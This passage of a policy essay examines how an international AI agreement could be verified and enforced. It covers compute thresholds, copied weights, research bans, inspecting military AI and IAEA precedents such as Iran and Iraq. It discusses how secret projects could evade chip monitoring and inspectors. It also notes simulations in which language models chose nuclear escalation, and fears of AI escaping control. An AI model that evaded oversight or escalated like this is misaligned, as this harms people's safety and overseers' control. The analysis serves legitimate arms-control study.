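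Regulators can lower a threshold, but this has drawbacks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own would miss some capable models, and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). Sacks's figure of 10²⁷ for leading models is consistent with Kaplan's disclosure that most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶, because the largest Claude models may exceed that level.

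The two men were arguing about American law, which one legislature can amend. A treaty is much slower to change. The IAEA took almost three and a half years to produce the Additional Protocol, and some states still have not accepted it. If compute needs fell sixfold each year, they would fall more than 400-fold in that time. An AI agreement would therefore need a threshold that its governing body could lower without new ratifications, or one that fell automatically each year.

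### Further training and copied weights

A developer can also improve a language model after pretraining, the largest part of its training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

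These comparisons are rough because Anthropic did not test all the models in the same way, but they show that inspectors could check a model's pretraining and still underestimate what the finished model can do. The report doesn't give the amount of compute used in the later training that produced the improvement. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement allows for gains from later training by setting a lower ceiling for it, 10²³ operations instead of 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower ceiling in about ten weeks.

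Anyone who wants to train a model further needs its weights. Some developers publish them, and no inspector can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Others keep them secret, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers company security unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. Libya had drawings for a bomb but lacked the industry to build one, whereas a government that stole a model's weights would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it.

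Running a model takes relatively few chips. Inspectors could try to restrict monitored chips to models on an approved list, which Scher compares to digital rights management, the software locks that publishers use against copying. Those locks have a poor record, and the restriction wouldn't apply to chips outside the monitoring system. So for weights that have already spread, an agreement would depend on finding small groups of chips, which satellites cannot do reliably. Companies and governments can do more before weights spread, by protecting those of the most capable models and agreeing on which models' weights nobody should publish.

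### Restricting the research itself

If better methods can undo a limit on compute, an agreement could restrict research into those methods. Scher and colleagues' draft does this, and Scher's later paper examines how to verify compliance. The restrictions would mainly cover research likely to make frontier AI more capable. They might also cover the design of better AI chips and research that would weaken the monitoring system, such as ways of training one model across many scattered sites. Scher doesn't specify exactly which research to restrict. Negotiators would have to, and they would find it difficult because research that makes a medical model more efficient may do the same for any other model.

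Scher lists 28 measures in four groups.

| Target | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Declared organisations likely to do such research | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training code for new methods, screening what users ask models to do |
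| The spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Protecting weights, algorithms and training data |

Several measures that could help detect such work have precedents outside arms control. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Other measures, such as polygraph tests, are weaker. The CIA uses polygraphs routinely, but scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening.

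Early tests of new AI research ideas use little compute, which can make them hard for inspectors to detect. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ operations. Much of this work would have fallen below even the draft agreement's monitoring threshold of 16 chips.

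Researchers run later tests at a larger scale because many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a big one. Other ideas help little until the scale is large. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 10 per cent more efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A secret group with a few dozen chips might discard such a method without learning how useful it is at larger scales.

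The group might then try its best ideas on a large declared cluster, perhaps disguised as permitted work. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the code of all substantial training on monitored chips for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. Software could do most of the reading and report only whether it had found something new, which would protect companies' secrets. This could keep new methods out of the largest data centres, but a government could still use them in a data centre it had never declared.

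The shortage of experts should also help. Estimates of how many people matter to frontier research range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher estimates tens of thousands. An intelligence agency could notice if several dozen well-known researchers stopped publishing and changed jobs. Scher also guesses that a legal ban would cut the effort going into such research to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level, since most people and investors obey the law.

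Earlier weapons programmes also depended on scarce expertise, which did not always expose them. The Soviet biological programme had tens of thousands of staff, yet outsiders learned its scale only from a defector. An AI project with 50 researchers would have far fewer people who might talk. The estimate of 1 to 10 per cent also seems more plausible for companies and universities than for a government project, whose staff would be obeying their own state.

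Restricting research would limit freedom more than counting chips does. Inspectors would interview scientists, read their code and perhaps monitor their computers. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Scher rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the most useful measures against secret projects, and they are also among the easiest to introduce.

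### When AI systems do the research

Both of Scher's advantages weaken as AI systems take over research. A secret project would no longer have to recruit scarce researchers, because it could run many copies of a capable model. Scher concludes that compute would then be the only essential input, and considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem for the whole scheme. Inspectors would benefit in one way, because reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything a scientist writes.

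A simple model shows how much this could matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

By this equation, a secret project with as much labour as a leading company but only 1 per cent of its research compute would progress at about 13 per cent of the company's pace. To match that pace, it would need about 43 times as much labour as the company. No government could secretly hire that many experts. It could perhaps use AI systems instead, but they need chips, which the project is short of. The exponents are an assumption, so these figures give only a sense of scale, but they support Tadepalli's view that rules on research compute would be worthwhile.

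Automated research is already speeding up AI progress. Tadepalli reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in research at Anthropic to AI itself, but argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the company's additional research compute. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly the point at which AI doubles the earlier pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it.

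Anthropic invited METR in but still redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove information that could help other developers. Inspectors checking a research ban would need the same kind of evidence, and some of them would come from a rival country.

An agreement could instead limit how much compute goes into research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips, classify it and publish the share spent on making models more capable. In one example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent and customers get more of the chips. Classifying jobs would at least divide the catch-all category of "internal research". Dean and Larsen say that the basic version is not robust enough to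 verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. At a company with a million chips, that is 60,000 chips, so the scheme could confirm a slowdown but could not rule out a sizeable hidden project.

### Lookalike missiles and military software

Weapons are a different problem because the AI inside them may run on a single chip and need no further training. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but not the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the two missiles as identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart with a radiation detector, because plutonium gives off neutrons and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. They could therefore identify a missile without taking it apart or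 learning how its warhead worked.

Two drones with the same airframe, camera and chip can also look identical even if one needs a person's approval before it fires and the other chooses its own targets. Only the software differs, and the owner can change it after the inspectors have left, whereas a software update could not have turned an SS-25 missile into an SS-20.

The data that a weapon relies on can matter as much as its software. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation, which found that the likely cause was out-of-date information in an AI targeting system that still listed the school as a military compound. If so, an inspector examining the missile beforehand would have found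 nothing wrong with it.

Inspectors might one day use mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break a neural network down into parts that people can understand, to find out what a weapon's software would do. Fujimoto and Benz judge that interpretability cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. A neutron detector measures a physical property, and both sides can test it on known missiles to learn how often it is wrong, but nobody has comparable error rates for interpretability. Inspectors would also need the network itself, which an army would be very reluctant to hand over, and proof that every deployed weapon ran the same network.

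Inspectors could instead test a weapon's behaviour, but tests can miss rare actions. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which five language models played national leaders. All five tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. If 300 tests produced no such choice, the rule of thumb for random checks would show only that it probably happens less than 1 per cent of the time in situations like those tested.

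A report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore focuses on the narrower question of whether AI could control a particular function at all. Inspectors and the weapon's owner would designate "verification zones", the parts of the weapon that AI must not control, such as the firing system. Inspectors would check the software in those zones and see which components any AI chips connect to. They would not need to see the rest, such as the navigation software.

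To detect later changes, they could record a hash of the approved code. They could also attach a sensor that picks up the faint electromagnetic radiation that electronics give off as they run, since altered code may produce a different pattern. The sensor is the closest of these ideas to the neutron detector, but it would show only that something had changed, not what the new code does. CSET says all the methods need more research to establish whether they would work in practice.

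Verification zones also suit only some rules. If a treaty required a person to approve every strike, inspectors could check that the firing system takes orders only from a human operator's controls. If it allowed autonomous weapons but required them to spare civilians, inspectors would have to judge how the AI behaves, and a verification zone would not help them do that. Governments may well agree to rules without any checks. Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight.

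### Does frontier AI still need large data centres?

Defenders of chip monitoring can accept most of this and reply that the most dangerous new models will still need a lot of compute. Kaplan's disclosure started an argument about this on LessWrong, an online forum. backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and would take about 10²⁶ with methods discovered since. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need more than three years for a run of that size.

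These are an outsider's guesses, but other evidence also supports the reply. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Companies have evidently used efficiency gains to build more capable models rather than smaller data centres. If this continues, new capabilities will generally appear first at sites that inspectors can find.

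Monitoring would then delay a hidden site's progress. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. If a capability first appears in a run of 10²⁷ operations, that site could match it after about two years if the compute needed falls at Ho and colleagues' central rate, three years if it falls threefold a year, and five if it falls twofold. If a research ban slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year (an invented figure), the delay would be eight or nine years. Chip monitoring and research restrictions therefore depend on each other, and Scher argues that neither would be enough alone.

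A few years' warning could be very valuable if governments used it to prepare, but it applies only to models that nobody has trained yet. Once a company has trained a dangerous model at a monitored site, anyone who obtains the weights can skip the training run that inspectors were watching for.

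## From suspicion to a finding of violation

IAEA inspectors can report a violation, but only governments can formally declare one. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who sends the report to the 35 governments on the agency's Board. If the Board finds that a violation has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it at once and reports the case to the UN Security Council, the General Assembly and all the agency's members. The Board can also suspend the agency's technical help, but only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country.

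### From the Board to the Security Council

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt 2009), by a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, explains that the procedure leaves a lot of room for politics. The Board doesn't have to make a finding even when the Director General has described a clear breach, and the Statute sets no deadline for reporting a breach to the Security Council.

Iran's first case reached the Security Council 27 months after the Director General's report. That report, issued in November 2003, described years of concealed work in breach of Iran's obligation to comply with its safeguards agreement. But the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, and had indicated that the Board could then settle the matter. The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005,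 and did not report it to the Security Council until February 2006. Iran objected that the inspectors had never used the word "non-compliance". Goldschmidt replies that a breach of an obligation to comply is the same thing, and that the same wording had been enough for the Board to act against Libya.

Iran's second case was also slow. The Board "deliberated for years" before its June 2025 finding and then deferred reporting it, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It voted to refer Iran to the Security Council only on 9 September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and Iran again rejected the legal basis, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

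Delaying a referral to the Security Council can be useful. In 2003, delay helped secure a temporary suspension of Iran's enrichment and wider access for inspectors, which an immediate referral might have prevented. The delay after June 2025 achieved much less, because Israel attacked the day after the finding and inspectors could soon no longer track the uranium.

### Libya, South Korea and Egypt

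Between 2003 and 2005 the IAEA's staff reported undeclared nuclear work in four countries to the Board, which treated them very differently.

| State | What the staff reported | What the Board did | What the Security Council received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2003 | Concealed enrichment and plutonium work | Found non-compliance after 22 months | A report after 27 months |
| Libya, 2004 | A secret weapons programme | Found non-compliance within three weeks | A report "for information purposes only" |
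| South Korea, 2004 | Undeclared experiments in enrichment and plutonium separation | Expressed serious concern, without a finding | Nothing |
| Egypt, 2005 | Undeclared uranium, thorium and irradiation experiments | Encouraged further cooperation, without a finding | Nothing |

South Korea reported the experiments itself in 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. It said scientists at a state research institute had carried them out without the government's knowledge. The amounts were small, and the Board welcomed South Korea's cooperation. But Goldschmidt notes that some of the country's early actions looked like attempts at concealment. South Korea was also taking part in the talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, so a referral would have been embarrassing.

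Egypt had failed to declare, among other things, 67 kg of a uranium compound, 3 kg of uranium metal and some fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. Some of its undeclared experiments took place between 1990 and 2003. Egypt said it had not understood its obligations and pointed out that its scientists had published some of the work. Goldschmidt finds the second excuse especially weak, because accepting it would let any government escape a finding of violation by publishing a paper.

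Goldschmidt accepts that neither country showed signs of military involvement or a policy of concealment, which makes both cases very different from Iran's. The Board therefore had good reason to be lenient. But Libya's case shows that the Board could have been lenient and still found a violation. Libya had tried to build a bomb, yet the Board commended its cooperation, the United States lifted sanctions, and by January 2008 Libya had a seat on the Security Council.

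The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counts six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history, not including South Korea or Egypt. Goldschmidt wants the Board to treat any special report on a country as a report of non-compliance unless the staff explicitly say otherwise. Some governments might object that the staff would then bury serious breaches in the agency's annual report. Goldschmidt thinks this unlikely, because a breach that later turned out to be part of a weapons programme would ruin the agency's credibility.

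Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* takes a more flexible view. It finds that none of the cases followed the process in the Statute and concludes that creativity and deft statecraft matter more than a formula. The argument is persuasive on how to respond to a violation, since Libya and North Korea plainly needed different treatment, but less so on whether to call something a violation, because governments will cite every exception in their own defence, as Iran has done.

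An AI body would probably face the South Korean problem often. Private companies do most AI development, so a government could plausibly say it did not know about an undeclared training run. The agreement would need to specify whether the state is still in breach if it reports the company and stops the work.

### What intelligence agencies supply

Information from governments revealed most of the secret nuclear sites described earlier. Their intelligence agencies can provide satellite images, intercepted messages, purchasing records and the testimony of defectors, most of which the IAEA cannot collect itself.

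Under the agency's Statute, members should share information that would help it, so the agency was designed to use tips. Baker and colleagues give two further reasons for leaving espionage to governments. States have spent decades building their intelligence services, and a new international body with the power to spy would expose every member to an additional risk.

The accused state often cannot examine the evidence against it, and so cannot properly rebut it. From 2005 the IAEA received documents about alleged Iranian work on a nuclear warhead, first from the United States and later from other countries. By 2011 it had more than a thousand pages and information from more than ten governments, and judged the material credible overall. Iran called the documents forgeries. For some of them, the governments that supplied them had not let the agency give Iran copies. This was understandable,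 because a document can reveal who copied it and a photograph can reveal what a satellite can see.

The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) recounts that the questions about Iran's possible military work stayed open until the agency's final assessment in December 2015. The assessment, which came ten years after the first documents, described a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and found no credible signs of weapons work after 2009.

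Inspectors can reduce their dependence on a tip by using it only to decide where to look. If samples from the site then contain undeclared uranium, the samples support the finding on their own and the source can stay secret. An AI inspectorate could do the same with a tip about a hidden data centre by visiting the site and counting the chips. A tip about a past training run would be harder to replace with evidence that inspectors could disclose, particularly if no trustworthy record of the run survived.

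Information can also flow from inspectors to national intelligence agencies. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, which badly damaged the commission's standing. According to Kelley, governments wanted the inspections in Libya to look international rather than like the work of one or two hostile states. Members agreed that two inspectors from nuclear-armed states, both with security clearances, would examine the bomb drawings. Kelley's last lesson from these missions is that credibility depends on inspectors' integrity.

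### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Most inspection failures involve missing a programme that exists. In Iraq, the American and British governments made the opposite mistake and went to war over programmes that did not exist, after inspectors had cast doubt on much of the evidence for them.

The nuclear case against Iraq relied heavily on claims that it had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges and had sought uranium from Niger. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented the claim about the tubes to the Security Council, and also claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons.

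ElBaradei answered the nuclear claims on 7 March. After 218 inspections at 141 sites, the IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Iraq's records and the tubes themselves suggested that Iraq had wanted the tubes for artillery rockets. The agency had asked for the documents about Niger for months, and soon after receiving them it recognised them as forgeries.

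A separate UN commission under Blix was looking for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and supervised their destruction, but found no active chemical or biological programme. Blix later said that its inspectors had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence agencies had suggested, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. But he did not declare Iraq free of banned weapons, because the country still could not account for some of its old stocks.

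On 16 March the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, said ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began four days later. The United States then sent more than a thousand people to search the country, and in 2004 they reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. They found some old chemical munitions but no stockpile. The story of the mobile laboratories had come largely from one Iraqi defector, who later admitted making it up. German intelligence had questioned him, but American analysts had been unable to interview him properly.

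Some simple arithmetic helps to explain why the inspections changed so few minds. Let p be the probability a government gives to a secret programme before a search, and d the chance that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the probability should fall to

p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d).

Suppose that d, the chance that inspectors would find a violation if there were one, is 90 per cent, and that they find nothing (all these figures are invented). A government that was 50 per cent sure of a violation should now be 9 per cent sure. But one that was 95 per cent sure would still be 66 per cent sure, and one that thought inspectors could never find anything would not change its mind.

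Strong suspicion was reasonable at first, given how often Iraq had lied in the 1990s. Intelligence agencies had also underestimated its nuclear programme before 1991 and did not want to repeat the mistake. But by March 2003 the inspectors had tested specific claims about the tubes and the Niger documents, and those claims had failed. This was stronger evidence than a search that found nothing. A government that had believed those claims should have lost some confidence in its other evidence too.

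### Whistleblowers and interviews at AI companies

An AI inspectorate would also depend on people, at least until the technical checks on chips improve. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification. These methods need little new technology and could reveal both violations of the agreement and attempts to defeat the technical checks.

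Large AI projects give inspectors many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. These lists leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

A whistleblower in a country under inspection might have no safe way to report. Baker and colleagues suggest that employers send relevant staff on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that its length couldn't identify a whistleblower. The staff could also read what their employer had declared about their work and say whether it was true. They would read it on a supervised computer whose screen neither the employer's representative nor the inspector could see. Inspectors would take only a hash, to confirm that the employer had shown its staff the same declaration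 it had submitted.

Rewards and offers of asylum could encourage people to speak, but rewards might also encourage false accusations. Baker and colleagues therefore propose paying only when inspectors can confirm the claim independently. This rule is sensible given the false reports of mobile laboratories in Iraq, but a person who made a true report would receive nothing if no evidence survived.

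How well this works depends on how likely each person is to talk, and the formula for random challenges also applies. If 287 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report that year is 94 per cent. If only 50 people know, it falls to 39 per cent. If 287 people know but each has only a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting, it is 25 per cent.

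The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that the chance of an insider coming forward can be much lower still. Wasil and colleagues report that the programme began in 1973 and had more than 50,000 staff. Its first major defector left in 1989. Even if staff averaged half that number over those years, there was only one major defector in about 400,000 person-years. At that rate, an AI project with 287 people would almost certainly stay secret. Soviet scientists had no office where they could report violations and faced terrible penalties, so a formal whistleblower programme should do better, but nobody knows how much better against a determined government.

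Interviews may work even on people who don't intend to report anything, because people who have agreed on a false story can contradict each other. To protect trade secrets, the two sides could agree on the questions in advance, though this would also make it easier to prepare answers. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them. Getting people to talk privately can also be difficult. By 7 March 2003, Blix's commission had asked 38 Iraqis for private interviews, and only ten had accepted on its terms.

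Automation may also reduce the number of witnesses. Baker and colleagues expect that people would still lead organisations and build data centres. They suggest that developers might be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. But a violator could have that training removed, so the proposal helps mainly because whoever removes it is one more person who might talk.

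Baker and colleagues suggest that weaker countries could rely on stronger ones for intelligence gathering, since the United States and China would each watch the other in its own interest. This would probably work for large violations that either rival wanted to expose. But other countries would be in the same position as before the Iraq war, when they had to judge secret evidence from a government that had already made up its mind.

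### Ambiguous evidence and worst-case thinking

Most evidence would fall between a clean record and a proven violation. Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a standing commission of experts from both sides. They could then investigate the suspicious site more closely, taking more samples and interviewing more staff. If that failed, the two sides could allow tests that reveal more information or let people examine the code directly. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

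Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for ambiguous violations. Without them, a state could commit several small breaches that added up to a large one, even though none was clear enough to punish. But partial penalties would sometimes punish honest states because of a faulty sensor.

Panda and McKeon warn against designing verification around the worst case. They acknowledge that governments cannot ignore such scenarios when the stakes are high, and that American planners never really stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. The comparable fears in AI are that a superintelligent system escapes control or that a rival crosses a critical threshold first. Good verification should make such fears easier to manage, because a government that knows more about its rival has less reason to assume the worst.

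A fast AI project leaves less time to deliberate than a bomb programme. For any monitoring scheme, Daley asks whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. At the rough speeds used earlier, 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in about four months. They could have completed seven such runs in the 27 months that Iran's first case took to reach the Security Council. A nuclear programme can also move quickly once a state has the material for a bomb, but the state usually spends years building plants first.

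Speed is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it matters a great deal which action a government takes. Suppose an alarm has a probability p of being real, a needless pause would cost C, and a pause during a real violation would prevent harm worth H. A pause is worthwhile if

p > C ÷ (C + H).

Switching off 100,000 chips for a week would waste about $34 million of computing at $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues assume for an H100. A pause that could prevent $1 billion of harm would be worthwhile even if the alarm had only about a 3 per cent chance of being real. Going to war would do vastly more damage than a pause, so it would require much stronger evidence.

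The formula also shows the problem with worst-case thinking, because if a government treats the possible harm as unlimited, the required probability falls to zero and every alarm justifies a shutdown. The agreement would have to set the threshold and the length of a pause in advance, and compensate honest owners for lost time to secure their cooperation.

A pause would stop only work on chips the inspectors knew about. It would also need the owner's cooperation, although Baker and colleagues point out that the parties could make refusal itself a violation. Governments would then at least be arguing about a plain fact, such as whether the chips were still running, while the harder question remained open.

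### When a finding changes little

Timely detection only helps if somebody then acts on it, and a carefully established violation may still go unpunished.

North Korea was the IAEA's clearest success at detection, and the Board found it in non-compliance within weeks of its refusal of a special inspection in 1993. The Security Council urged it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of its first nuclear test. The Board reported Syria to the Council in 2011 over the reactor at Al Kibar, and the Council took no action. More sensitive instruments would have made little difference in either case.

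Wasil and colleagues find the same weakness in other treaties. Russian vetoes protected Syria when it kept using chemical weapons. The United States has determined that Russian forces used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but in 2024 the OPCW called the evidence before it "insufficiently substantiated" and had not opened an official inspection. Russia was, however, voted off the organisation's Executive Council.

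Agreements between two countries have no judge to appeal to. Under START I, a joint commission settled disputes by consensus, which worked while both sides wanted the treaty. When the United States reported Russia's non-compliance with New START in January 2023, that treaty's commission had not met since October 2021. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month, and in June the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

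Wasil and colleagues conclude that the designers of an AI institution must decide what it may do by itself and how much it would rely on the Security Council and on individual member states. The Security Council would be of little use against the United States or China, because each could veto any penalty against itself. An AI body might have more influence over most other countries, particularly if its members controlled the supply of chips and agreed to withhold them from violators.

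Governments have found one way around the veto. When the Security Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it arranged for the old sanctions to return 30 days after a complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to stop them from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and six earlier resolutions came back into force the next month, as Kitsell (2025) told the Board in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*. The United States and China could write a similar rule into an AI agreement, if each would accept it before knowing who might be accused first. But Russia and China have refused to recognise the restored sanctions on Iran, and nobody can make them apply those sanctions.
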